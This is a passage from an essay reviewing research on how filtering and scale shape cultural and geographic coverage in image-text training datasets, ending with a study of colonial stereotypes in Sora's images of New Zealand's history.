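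The true figure is probably much nearer the lower limit. Some of the unplaced pictures have no country at all, such as a drawing with the caption "Medieval knight on horse carrying a flag - Vector". For the three continents to make up even 20% of all the pictures, they would need about 28% of the unplaced ones, nearly three times their share of the rest. Their share of the unplaced pictures might even be lower than their share of the rest, because an American writing for other Americans has little reason to mention that a kitchen is in the US. Captions like "African mask", which name a continent but no country, would raise it. Basu and colleagues did not measure either effect.

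The uncertainty also depends heavily on the subject. The same calculation for five of the 20 things gives these ranges:

| Subject | Captions without a usable place | Africa, South America and Oceania among the rest | Possible share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 12.8% | 21.1% | 18.4–31.2% |
| Flag | 19.8% | 13.2% | 10.6–30.4% |
| House | 37.1% | 7.2% | 4.5–41.6% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% | 7.2% | 1.2–84.2% |
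| Wedding dress | 85.9% | 10.6% | 1.5–87.4% |

Captions are a fairly good guide to which country an image shows when the subject is an island or a flag, but they are almost useless when it is a kitchen. This is a problem because a model needs pictures of ordinary rooms to show more of a country than its scenery and monuments.

Researchers can therefore measure part of a dataset's coverage without provenance records. Place names in captions are enough to establish that the US and Europe dominate the located pictures, but a developer cannot rely on them to tell whether a new dataset has more Nigerian kitchens than the last one. Basu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and ask future dataset builders to document the provenance of images more systematically where they can. Their project page links to the code and to samples with the countries added, so others can repeat the count.

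### Why Iceland and China came first

Nayeem and Rafiei also counted countries, but with a fixed list of 3,413 terms instead of a language model. The list contains country names in ten languages or scripts, adjectives such as "Japanese", and a selection of cities. A country gets four points for each of its names in the text, three for each adjective and two for each city. They assign the text to the country with the highest score and leave out texts with a tie or no match.

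They applied this to five collections, which were DataComp1B, CC12M, the English part of WIT (from Wikipedia), RedCaps (from Reddit) and COYO-700M (from Common Crawl). The US came first in four of them, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the assigned texts. In CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.2%, and the US had 10.0%.

Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants, so its score is probably inflated. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest repeated content, a few dominant websites or habits of caption writing as causes. Their matching method may also be responsible. The list includes German country names, the German name for Iceland is "Island", and the program converts everything to lower case before matching. Unless someone removed that entry, every English caption with the word "island" would give Iceland four points. The paper describes a filter for common words among the city names, but not among the country names.

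This would also explain why Basu and colleagues found the US and the UK at the top in CC12M, even though "island" was one of their 20 words. Gemini reads the whole caption and should not confuse an island with Iceland. But the explanation is incomplete, because Nayeem and Rafiei used the same list on the other four collections and Iceland did not come first in any of them. CC12M's captions would need to mention islands unusually often, or repeated content may also have played a part. Counting how many of the "Iceland" captions contain the word "island" but no reference to Iceland would settle the matter.

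Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M for country names and adjectives and, surprisingly, China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France (1.71 million), the US (1.67 million) and India (1.59 million). Porcelain may have inflated China's total, since alt text for a "bone china tea set" could count as Chinese, but the researchers do not discuss this. Only 24% of the images for China showed a person, compared with 36% for the US, which would fit porcelain but would equally fit photographs of factory goods. If about 4% of the matches for China were wrong, France would be first, and if about 6% were wrong, the US would also be ahead of China.

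Phrases such as "French doors" and "French bulldog" can also falsely add to France's count. The US count probably misses many pictures, because neither description of a word list mentions American states. A caption like "beach house in Florida" would then not count for any country. Basu and colleagues told Gemini to assign states to the US. This may be one reason why they found 33.6% of DataComp1B's located captions in North America, while Nayeem and Rafiei found only 13.6% in the US, though the two samples also contain different kinds of picture.

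The word "Indian" may be the most damaging ambiguity for heritage. Both word lists match adjectives, so a picture of an "Indian headdress" from the Great Plains would probably count towards India. The error would overstate India's coverage and hide pictures of Indigenous Americans.

The general result still holds. Nayeem and Rafiei found an average correlation of 0.78 between a country's share of GDP and its share of the assigned texts, close to the figure from Basu and colleagues. GDP also predicted the number of pictures much better than population did. In equal samples of French, German, Spanish and Japanese texts from WIT, the US share was 8.5%, against 20.0% in a comparable English sample, but the ten largest economies still had more than half of the total. Girrbach and colleagues, who compared countries by population, also found too few pictures from Africa, South America and Southeast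 Asia. Simple word matching is enough to reveal this pattern, but not to determine which country has the largest share.

### The place in the picture and the person behind the camera

The three audits measure which places captions mention, not where the pictures come from. Basu and colleagues sometimes treat the two as the same, for example when they say that captions "originate from" a country. But Nayeem and Rafiei state that their count does not show where a photograph or its maker is from.

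For museum objects the difference can be large. In the invented caption "Benin bronze, British Museum, London", Nayeem and Rafiei's rules would give the Republic of Benin four points for "Benin" and the UK five for "British" and "London" together, assuming that "British" is on the list. The picture would count as British. Assigning it to Benin would also be wrong, because the kingdom that produced the bronzes was in what is now Nigeria. Gemini might do better, but its instructions were to extract the main location, and London would be a reasonable choice. A provenance record would list separately where the object was made, where it is now and where the photographer lives.

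The photographer matters because visitors may choose different subjects from residents. *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for finding bias in image datasets, examined this in YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with the tags that users added. It classified the pictures as the work of locals or tourists, mainly by comparing the language of the tags with the languages of the country where each picture was taken. Many countries with few pictures also had a low proportion by locals. For these countries, even a small count overstates how many pictures show a resident's view.

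Language is an imperfect guide to who is local, as the researchers acknowledge. A Moroccan who tags pictures in English to reach more people could pass for a tourist, and a British visitor to a country where English is an official language could pass for a local. The researchers also compared the two groups' pictures using image-recognition models and found no notable difference. This is weak evidence against the assumption that tourists' pictures are necessarily more exotic, since a program that recognises a temple or a crowd in both sets may still miss that only the tourists posed someone in ceremonial dress. Basu and colleagues cite a later study of African pictures on Flickr, which concluded that they often reflect a Western perspective.

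A few contributors can also have a large influence on a dataset. According to *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017), an earlier analysis of YFCC100M found that it leaned towards the US and that some users had contributed far more than others. If a dataset has only a few hundred pictures of a country, one visitor who uploaded many of them could determine much of what a model learns about it. This is hard to check in LAION's data, which has no column for the photographer.

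### Heritage is mostly missing from the counts

Basu and colleagues left out broad categories such as food and festivals because these take different forms in different cultures. This makes sense for a comparison between countries, because a search for "festival" would find "Diwali festival in Jaipur" but miss "Diwali in Jaipur", and the count would depend on how people write captions. But the differences between cultures are what matters for heritage. Of the 20 things they counted, jewellery and wedding dresses come closest to heritage, and for both about 85% of the captions had no usable location. "Wedding dress" is also a poor search term for many wedding clothes, such as a red sari, which a seller would probably call a sari.

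Girrbach and colleagues looked more directly at what the pictures show. They had a model describe each person in LAION-400M, then looked for topics that appeared with one group more often than expected by chance. South Asian men were associated with cricket, kabaddi and Bollywood, and Southeast Asian women with markets, fruit and natural medicine. The topics for Middle Eastern men included weapons, the military and deserts, while those for white people included ageing, pregnancy and flowers. The researchers conclude that white people are the default in the dataset, and that others are shown mainly through their region, its traditions or its conflicts.

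This resembles the exoticising pattern in generated pictures, but the method may exaggerate it. The team trained its ethnicity classifier on pictures whose captions included words related to each group, such as country names, so the classifier may identify a South Asian man more readily at a cricket match than in an office. The descriptions also came from a biased model. Cricket and Bollywood are popular among South Asians themselves, so their association with the region is not simply a cliché invented by outsiders.

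A proper count of heritage would have to start from a list of named things, such as kente cloth, Great Zimbabwe or the Day of the Dead. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2024 study that used this method. Udandarao and others took 4,029 concepts from standard tests of image models and counted them in LAION-400M, checking whether the word for each concept was in the caption and whether an image-tagging program also recognised the thing in the picture. To do the same for heritage, researchers would need a program that can tell kente from other patterned cloth, and they would still miss any kente captioned "African fabric".

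## Filters and languages: what DataComp and Google's WebLI leave out

The country audits counted what remained in a dataset after filtering. To find out what a filter removes, researchers also need the collection as it was before filtering, which LAION did not save. DataComp, a research competition in selecting training data, published its starting collection, CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. It invited teams to pick the most useful part. DataComp's own best selection, DataComp1B, relied partly on a CLIP filter.

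Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the CLIP step on the small version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million pairs. They followed DataComp's rule of keeping the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, which set the cut-off at 0.243 and left 3.84 million pairs. They then sorted the pairs into groups and calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept. The overall pass rate was 0.30.

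### What the CLIP filter keeps

In a random sample of 100,000 captions, a language detector labelled 35.5% as English, and 48% of those passed the CLIP filter. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates, possibly because they resemble English. Hong and colleagues expected English to do best, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, but the effect is large. If 30% of the whole sample passed, about 17,000 English pairs and 13,000 others remained. English would then have risen from 35.5% to about 57% of the pairs, and the pass rate for all other languages combined would be about 20%.

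Hong and colleagues extend this criticism to the non-English part of LAION-5B. But LAION used a multilingual version of CLIP for those pairs, so the gap there may be smaller.

Web addresses showed a similar pattern. Among country domains with at least 10,000 pairs, most of those with the highest pass rates belonged to Western countries, and most of those with the lowest belonged to non-Western ones. When the researchers grouped websites by server location, they again found lower pass rates for most countries outside the West. Server location is weaker evidence, since a Kenyan newspaper can host its site in the United States. Among well-known news sites, pairs from American and British sites passed much more often than pairs from the rest.

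Images from stock-photo sites passed the filter most often, at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category. This is probably because stock agencies describe exactly what is visible, since customers search for it. A caption like "Grandmother the day before the wedding" is harder to match with its picture than "Woman cooking in a kitchen", although its picture may show more of how a family lives. Stock agencies sell licences, so the filter also favours pictures whose owners expect payment. Hong and colleagues found stock thumbnails without watermarks in the data and suspected that DataComp had collected them without a licence.

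### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for cases in which a group that is already small in the raw collection also loses a larger share of its pictures. Suppose a collection has 900 pairs with French captions and 100 with Swahili ones, with pass rates of 0.30 and 0.15. After filtering, 270 French pairs and 15 Swahili pairs remain, and the Swahili share has fallen from 10% to 5.3%. In general:

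new ratio = old ratio × (pass rate of the larger group ÷ pass rate of the smaller group)

Here the ratio doubles from 9:1 to 18:1. A second filter with the same bias would double it again to 36:1, which is a reason to worry about datasets that developers filter several times.

The measured example concerns gender. Amazon's face-recognition service found about 11,000 pictures with a single face in a sample of 100,000. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women, and afterwards there were 63.9% more. Pictures of men therefore passed about 15% more often than pictures of women (1.639 / 1.421). The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but both were below 30%, so the relative difference was much larger.

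Hong and colleagues used CLIP vectors to sort the faces roughly by race. Two thirds of the raw pictures fell into the white group, but pictures in the Black and Latino groups passed the filter more often. Only the Asian group had a lower pass rate than the white group. A high pass rate is not always a good sign, however. Captions with words for Asian or Latin American people passed more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues connect this with sexualised stereotypes of Asian and Latina women, although some of the combinations they compared were rare.

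### How much of the gap comes from the filter

Hong and colleagues are careful not to overstate their findings, since they inferred people's identities and the pictures' origins from faces, words, web addresses and servers, all of which can mislead. They also make no causal claim, because even a fair filter would keep more pairs from a region whose websites have better alt text. Much of the apparent bias against countries is probably due to language, as the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller among English captions alone. In that comparison, some non-Western countries had high pass rates, though many still had low ones.

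Researchers can test for a bias against places by changing a picture's caption while keeping the picture the same. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) compares neutral captions with versions that include words such as "American", "European", "Asian" or "African". The CLIP-based score rose slightly with "American" and "European" and fell most with "African". Averaged over the four words, it fell by about 2% in each of three picture collections. At DataComp's cut-off, a 2% fall is only 0.005, but many image-caption pairs can lie close to a cut-off, as they did in LAION-5B.

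Part of this drop in score may be correct, because collections of this kind often consist largely of Western pictures. Adding "African" to the caption of a photograph of a street in Ohio, for example, ought to lower its score. A better test would use photographs taken in African countries.

There is clearer evidence that the language problem leads developers to discard useful pictures. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), researchers translated captions into English before filtering. This changed the mix of original caption languages that passed the filter, and models trained on the result did better than models trained on the original captions. The researchers got the full benefit only when they rescored the entire pool after translation. Translating only the captions that had already passed was not enough, because the filter had removed good pictures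 whose original captions CLIP scored badly.

### What English-only training misses

Google has run the largest experiments on this question, using WebLI, its private collection of image-text pairs from the web. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models, which work on the same principle as CLIP, on three versions of the data. One version had only pairs with English captions, another had pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the multilingual version, with every caption machine-translated into English. The team trained three models on each version, giving every model the same amount of training, 10 billion pairs.

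The researchers tested each model by giving it a photograph and a list of names and checking whether it picked the right one. The landmark test has 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. Dollar Street has pictures of household objects from homes in 63 countries, along with each family's income. GeoDE covers everyday objects from six world regions, and MaRVL covers concepts chosen by native speakers of five languages. Most pictures in ImageNet and COCO, the usual benchmarks, come from Western countries.

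| Test (% correct) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding a picture's caption) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

Recognition of landmarks improved most. An English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, while one trained on all languages identified it correctly. The other gains were uneven, at between one and two points. In MaRVL, the translated data helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but made little difference to Tamil and Swahili ones. On Dollar Street, the gap between the richest and poorest households remained wide, though it shrank from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

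Pouget and colleagues then checked whether language still mattered after quality filtering. They used an internal Google model to remove about 60% of the data, then trained one model on the English pairs and another on the translated worldwide ones. With worldwide data, landmark recognition rose from 28.21% to 30.67% and Dollar Street from 46.05% to 48.28%, while ImageNet fell from 66.96% to 66.32% and COCO from 56.72% to 52.80%. The scores are lower than in the table partly because these models were trained for only a tenth as long. Quality filtering therefore did not remove the disadvantage of English-only data. The effect of the filter itself can't be measured from these results, because the team trained no unfiltered model for the same short time.

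The bottom rows of the table help explain why English-only training became common. A developer who looks only at ImageNet and COCO will conclude that it works better. Mixing the data, however, reduces the trade-off between landmark recognition and ImageNet. When the team combined the English and the translated worldwide data in equal parts, landmark recognition reached 48.3% and ImageNet 69.7%, which kept about four fifths of the gain on landmarks with a third of the loss on ImageNet.

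A benchmark can cover many languages without covering many cultures. On XM3600, which has captions in 36 languages, the three kinds of model did about equally well with English text. Pouget and colleagues looked through its pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Cars appeared in 12 of the 100 pictures for the Arab world.

### From one billion pairs to a hundred billion

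Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, enlarged WebLI to 100 billion pairs without filtering for quality or language. They compared it with random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times, while those trained on the full collection went through it once. Any difference therefore came from the variety of the data, not longer training.

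For the largest model, the first tenfold increase in training data cut the average error on the usual Western benchmarks from 27.3% to 24.5%, and the second brought no further improvement. On six tests of cultural coverage, the average error fell both times, from 46.7% to 41.8% and then to 39.5%.

The individual gains from the last 90 billion pairs are modest. The error rate fell from 40.1% to 38.8% on landmarks and from 48.6% to 47.4% on Dollar Street's household objects. The largest improvement, from 59.1% to 53.7%, was in guessing which country a Dollar Street picture came from after seeing ten examples per country. Wang and colleagues also write that scale reduces disparities between groups. Their figures support this for world regions in GeoDE, but on Dollar Street the largest model's gap between rich and poor households narrowed only from 32.2 points with 1 billion pairs to 32.1 with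 100 billion.

Scale also does little for a language that hardly appears on the web. Māori made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million pairs out of 100 billion. When the largest model had to find the right Māori caption for a picture, it failed about 99% of the time, however large the collection. But for Telugu, which made up 0.036%, the error rate in finding a picture from its caption fell from 98.2% to 79.6% as the collection grew.

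In a separate experiment, the team raised the share of Māori, Telugu and five other rare languages to 1% each. Average results for these languages improved considerably, while results for the common ones fell slightly. For Māori, this meant showing the model the same pairs about a thousand times as often, which adds no new pictures.

Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the earlier work. They made three English collections of 5 billion pairs each. One was a random sample, one contained pairs chosen with CLIP, and one contained pairs chosen by a filter that Google had trained on multilingual web data. Since language and size were the same, only the method of selection differed. These are the errors after 30 billion training examples:

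| Test (% wrong) | Random sample | CLIP filter | Google's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six cultural tests | 49.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Landmarks | 44.2 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Country of a Dollar Street picture | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

This is stronger evidence against quality filters than the pass rates in CommonPool, because it comes from a controlled experiment and shows the effect on trained models. The CLIP filter mainly harmed the recognition of places, possibly because people often name a place without describing the picture. A caption such as "Our week in Kumasi" would score badly with a photograph of a market, so the filter would remove pairs that connect a scene with a city. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

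Google's own filter improved the recognition of household objects but made the recognition of landmarks far worse, which suggests that training a filter on worldwide data may not solve the problem.

The benefit of filtering also depends on how long a developer trains. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered data led the random sample by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 4.4 points on landmarks. By 30 billion, its lead on ImageNet had shrunk to 0.4 points, which may be chance, and the random sample was ahead on landmarks. A university group with few computers therefore has much more reason to filter than a large company does.

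### The case for scale over provenance

None of these improvements required anyone to find out who took a picture, what community it shows or who agreed to its use. The researchers used only the language of the text, machine translation and more data. Recording the origins of 100 billion pictures would be very expensive, and for most of them the information probably no longer exists. A developer who wants to include more of the world could achieve a good deal by keeping captions in all languages and filtering less. I think this is the strongest argument against treating provenance as a precondition for better coverage.

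Outsiders cannot inspect WebLI. Wang and colleagues say that company policy prevents them from releasing the data, metadata or code, and suggest that others build a similar collection from public web pages. But a rebuilt collection would not show how many pictures of Cameroon are in Google's, or how many of those were taken by tourists. Outsiders have only the scores on tests that Google's researchers selected, and a community learns nothing from those scores if none of the tests include its heritage.

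In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), a team led by Meta, partly answer this objection. They criticise CLIP filters, whose effects nobody can trace because OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, and WebLI, which Google has not disclosed. Their method uses public web pages and replaces the CLIP filter with separate lists for each language, made up of words and titles from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet.

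1. A program detects the language of a caption and looks for entries from that language's list.
2. It discards the pair if the caption contains none of them.
3. It counts how many captions contain each entry.
4. If an entry occurs n times, the program keeps each match with a probability of t/n, or always if n is below t.

For English, the limit t is 170,000 matches per entry, so the program keeps about one in ten matches for a word that occurs in 1.7 million captions and every match for a temple named in 3,000. Other languages have fewer captions, so the English limit would let their common words crowd out rare ones. The program sets t separately for each language so that rare entries always account for about 6% of the matches.

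According to the project page for Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025), accuracy on landmark recognition rose from 52.8% with English data to 65.8% with worldwide data and the same amount of training, and to 69.0% with 2.3 times as much. Accuracy on Dollar Street hardly changed, from 37.2% to 37.9%. On ImageNet, it fell slightly with the same amount of training but rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with more. A smaller model lost accuracy on ImageNet even with the extra training. The trade-off that Pouget and colleagues found therefore seems to depend partly on model size and training length.

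Meta has published the code and the models, so others can criticize the selection rules. One criticism is that the lists are filters too, even though Chuang and colleagues describe their approach as a "no-filter philosophy". The lists cover the 329 languages with a Wikipedia, out of roughly 7,000 spoken worldwide. They could exclude an image of a ceremony that has no article and whose name is not a common word in any of these Wikipedias, unless the caption also includes a more ordinary word, such as "dance".

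Collecting more images does not resolve the problem of consent. If a museum asks visitors not to copy a photograph of a sacred mask, a larger dataset with fewer filters is more likely to include it. Better coverage can therefore conflict with respect for the source community, and a developer without provenance records cannot tell which images are affected.

### Filters designed for coverage

Some recent work tries to make data selection fairer. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a method in which a model helps choose its own training data. The researchers acknowledge that such a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned, so they mix in other data. As an idea for later work, they suggest balancing the data by cultural practice, language and place, or filtering some groups less strictly than others.

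Treating each language separately is fairly easy, since the language is evident from the text, and it seems worthwhile. In *UberWeb* (2026), a text-only study, better selection of English data improved results in other languages by 3.9% on average, while selection methods designed for each language improved them by up to 16.9%.

Treating pictures differently by country or culture is much harder. A developer who wants a lower cut-off for pictures from Ghana must first know which pictures are from Ghana, and 55% of the English captions that Basu and colleagues sampled from Re-LAION did not give a usable place. Collecting more data can enlarge every group at once without any provenance records, but a developer needs some record of origin to favour a particular group.

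Small projects avoid the difficulty by starting with a known subject. The makers of *ChinaHeritaQA* (2026), a set of questions about World Heritage sites in China, collected tourists' pictures from social media and used CLIP the other way round. They wrote descriptions of common tourist pictures that have nothing to do with heritage, and removed a picture only if it closely matched one of them:

remove the picture if s_c ≥ τ_c

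Here c is the category of unwanted picture that fits best, s_c is the highest CLIP score between the picture and that category's descriptions, and τ_c is the category's cut-off. A picture of a shrine that CLIP cannot identify stays in, whereas an ordinary CLIP filter might reject it because it matches the shrine's name poorly. People then check every remaining picture, which suits a heritage collection but would be impossible for billions of pictures.

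*SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) describes a small model for Southeast Asian languages, trained on about 1.75 million image-text pairs chosen for the region and on CC12M, a general English dataset. The regional data improved searches in the local languages, and CC12M preserved the model's ability to recognize other subjects. The amount of data still varied greatly between languages.

Among larger projects, *Youtu-VL* (2026) reports that choosing pictures by concept favours common things, so its developers added a separate search for rare ones. An unusual breed of dog would qualify as well as a Ghanaian cloth, so the search does not specifically target culturally neglected subjects. Developers may also need quality filters less than they assume, since *FineVision* (2025) found that training only on examples with high quality scores generally gave no better results than training on everything.

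### Recognising a place and drawing it

These experiments all test whether a model can connect an existing picture with a name, a caption or a country. None measures what an image generator produces. The results are still relevant to image generation, since some generators use CLIP to process the user's request and many developers use it to select training data. Chuang and colleagues expect their method to benefit image generation too, but they tested only recognition.

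Improvements in one kind of model do not always carry over to another. Wang and colleagues built their models into PaliGemma, a Google system that gives written answers to questions about pictures, and found no consistent benefit from the larger collections. Most of those questions had little to do with culture, so the result is better evidence about transfer in general than about heritage.

Guessing the country is an especially doubtful measure of fairness, although it is the task where scale helped most and CLIP filtering did most harm. A model could often be right by assigning every turban to India and every sombrero to Mexico, or it could improve by learning what ordinary Indian kitchens look like, and the two cannot be told apart from the score alone. Pouget and colleagues state that they are studying cultural diversity, not stereotypes. Wang and colleagues did measure gender bias, and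 their largest model preferred the label "male" to "female" for about 85% of random pictures or slightly more, whether it had trained on 1 billion pairs or 100 billion.

A direct test would be to train the same image generator on filtered and unfiltered data and compare the two versions' pictures of, say, a Nigerian kitchen. Researchers outside Google could do this with CommonPool, which still includes the pairs that the CLIP filter would remove.

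## Sora's pictures of New Zealand's past: when the archive is colonial

Keeping more of the web in a training set helps only if someone made the missing pictures and put them online, which is often not the case for earlier centuries. Nobody photographed a Māori village in the 1700s, and Europeans made most of the surviving paintings and photographs of New Zealand from the 1800s.

Olli Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, studied how OpenAI's image generator Sora depicts the history of New Zealand, or Aotearoa in Māori, by asking it for scenes from the 1700s to the 1860s. The study appeared in *Kōtuitui*, a New Zealand social-science journal, according to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*. Hellmann (2025) summarised it for general readers in *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias*.

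### A valley and a portrait

Hellmann kept the prompts open-ended to find out what Sora would add unasked. The same prompt gave nearly the same picture again and again.

The prompt "New Zealand in the 1700s" produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with a few Māori figures as decoration. The valley had no food gardens and no pā, the fortified settlements where many Māori lived. Hellmann compares the picture to the Romantic landscapes of nineteenth-century colonial painters such as John Gully. Those paintings presented the country as untouched and unclaimed, which helped justify taking it.

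The prompt "A Māori in the 1860s" produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak against a plain backdrop. It closely resembled a carte de visite, a small portrait mounted on card. European photographers usually staged such pictures of Māori and supplied props to make the sitter look like an "authentic native". The generated portrait shows nothing of Māori communities' political and armed resistance to British rule in the 1860s, or of colonial forces' attempts to confiscate their land.

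In other pictures, Captain Cook appeared as a calm bringer of civilisation. Hellmann concludes that Sora made colonisation look peaceful and consensual, and argues that such pictures could weaken support for Māori claims to sovereignty and redress. That effect is plausible, but the study did not test how the pictures influence viewers.

The valley is bad history, since people lived, gardened and built there, and a historian could correct it by pointing to gardens and pā. The portrait is a good imitation of a real kind of photograph, but Sora kept producing the same kind of portrait, and no single picture of a Māori person in the 1860s would be the right one.

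Image generators also produce clichés of neighbouring Australia. In *‘Australiana’ images made by AI are racist and full of tired cliches*, Leaver and Srdarov found racist and sexist stereotypes in AI pictures of Australians.

Researchers can no longer repeat Hellmann's study on the same service. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, and users should go to ChatGPT for images. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API, the version for software developers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring Sora back, though a revived version may well use a different model. It is also uncertain which model Hellmann tested. OpenAI presented Sora as a video generator, but its website also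 made still images, and Hellmann's examples are stills.

### Who made the archive

Hellmann's explanation is that colonial pictures survive in digital archives and online museum collections, often without context, and that Sora very probably learned from them. Someone has to keep, digitise, publish and caption a picture before it can reach a training set this way, and colonial institutions made many of the early decisions in this process.

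Foka and Griffin (2024), in *AI, Cultural Heritage, and Bias*, argue that collections are biased before any software processes them. Colonisers bought or seized many of the objects, every collection is selective, and the descriptions are often outdated. They cite a 2021 study of the Google Arts and Culture website, which found that decisions about what to digitise, publish and promote added bias. An old catalogue card for a photograph of a man in a cloak might read "Native chief, New Zealand". Used as a caption, it would teach a model to connect the word "native" with a cloak, and it would leave out the man's name and iwi (tribe).

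Replacing old captions with machine-written ones may not help. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues collected more than 3,800 captions that Midjourney produced for 100 archival photographs of "human zoos", shows that exhibited colonised people and were common in Europe and the US from the 1870s to the 1930s. Some captions reduced the people to a type, erased their culture or presented them as alien. Since developers now train many image models on machine-written captions, a new model could learn the showman's view of these photographs even after a museum has corrected its catalogue.

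Pictures and objects that communities keep themselves are less likely to be online. Citizen, Herangi and Tawhiao (2024) say in *Weaving Potentialities and AI* that publishing copies of one Māori collection on the web would expose it to AI scraping. Such caution is reasonable and part of a wider Māori effort to control their own data, but it leaves the colonial share of the online archive larger than it would otherwise be.

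### What a perfect record would change

Suppose a museum has complete records for a carte de visite from 1865, identifying the photographer, the sitter and his iwi, and showing that the studio owned the cloak he wore and sold prints to collectors in London. A reader of these records can see that the portrait was a commercial product made for European buyers. But the records don't change the picture, and a model trained on it still learns the pose, the backdrop and the cloak.

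One way the records can affect the model is through the caption. If a caption reads "staged studio portrait, cloak supplied by the photographer", the model may learn to connect the staged look with those words, and a request for a Māori man that leaves them out might then produce a different kind of picture. Foka and Griffin recommend annotations of roughly this kind, with tags for period, cultural context and possible stereotypes. They did not test whether a generator trained on such tags would produce different pictures. It could do so only if the training set also contained unstaged pictures.

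The other way is through selection. Some Māori commissioned portraits for their own families, and good records would help a developer distinguish these from portraits made for collectors. If a training set had 95 collectors' portraits and 5 family ones, showing the model each family portrait 19 times as often would give the two groups equal weight. Without records, nobody could identify the five family portraits. But repetition adds no new pictures, as with the Māori captions in Google's experiment, and it can't help if the training set has no family portraits.

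Provenance makes the colonial view visible but doesn't remove it. It also covers only the pictures that exist. A museum can record who painted a valley as empty and for whom, but it has no entry for the gardens the painter left out. To notice the omission, someone has to know the history from other sources, such as Māori accounts or archaeology.

### From the picture back to the data

Hellmann acknowledges that the sources of Sora's training data are unknown. According to The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, an OpenAI executive told the Wall Street Journal that she was not sure whether the company had used videos from YouTube or Facebook. OpenAI has been slightly more open about the older DALL-E. Foka and Griffin report that it was trained on about 650 million image-text pairs from public sources, but that figure does not show how many were colonial portraits.

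So the cause is inferred from the pictures. The inference is fairly good for the portrait, because a model could hardly imitate the format of a carte de visite without training on similar pictures. It is much harder to infer how common such pictures were in the training data.

Hellmann attributes the near-identical results to the way such systems predict the most likely combination of visual elements. But guidance, the setting that reduces variety, can also make a merely common kind of picture dominate the results. As a simple illustration, suppose that half the training pictures for a prompt are studio portraits, 30% show fighting and 20% show village life, and that the generator turns each share p into

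p^k ÷ (the sum of all the shares, each raised to the power k)

With k = 1, the output has the same mix of subjects as the training set. With k = 4, portraits rise from 50% to 87% of the output (0.0625 ÷ 0.0722), while fighting falls to 11% and village life to 2%. Real generators do not follow such a neat rule, but someone who saw only the output could not tell this generator from one with k = 1 and a training set that was 87% portraits. So Sora's repetitiveness is weak evidence that its sources were equally uniform.

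The archive is more varied than Sora's valley suggests. Sydney Parkinson, an artist on Cook's first voyage, drew a pā built on top of a rock arch in 1769. If Sora's training data included pictures like that, there were probably too few to affect its output for such a general prompt.

Image models also make errors when depicting heritage that Europeans have documented for centuries. Foka and Griffin asked DALL-E 2 for a photograph of an archaic kouros, a type of ancient Greek statue of a nude young man. One of the figures looked female, and another wore something like a Corinthian helmet. These are only two pictures from an old model, but they show that a wrong picture is not by itself evidence of a colonial source. Their other test is less useful because it compared the model's version of a medieval German map with a map from 1581, which is after the Middle Ages.

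### Old styles, golden light and rewritten prompts

The date in a prompt is enough to change a picture's style. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three open models. Their prompts combined 100 activities with ten periods, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century", and never named a country. A classifier sorted the pictures by style. The table gives the most common style and its share of the pictures. For the last column, the researchers asked SDXL explicitly for photorealism and discouraged black and white.

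| Period | FLUX.1 | SD3 | SDXL | SDXL, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | Painting, 88% | Painting, 86% | Engraving, 93% | Engraving, 83% |
| 18th century | Painting, 84% | Painting, 79% | Engraving, 89% | Engraving, 80% |
| 19th century | Painting, 58% | Painting, 64% | Engraving, 61% | Engraving, 51% |
| 1910s | Monochrome photo, 75% | Monochrome photo, 82% | Monochrome photo, 73% | Painting, 78% |

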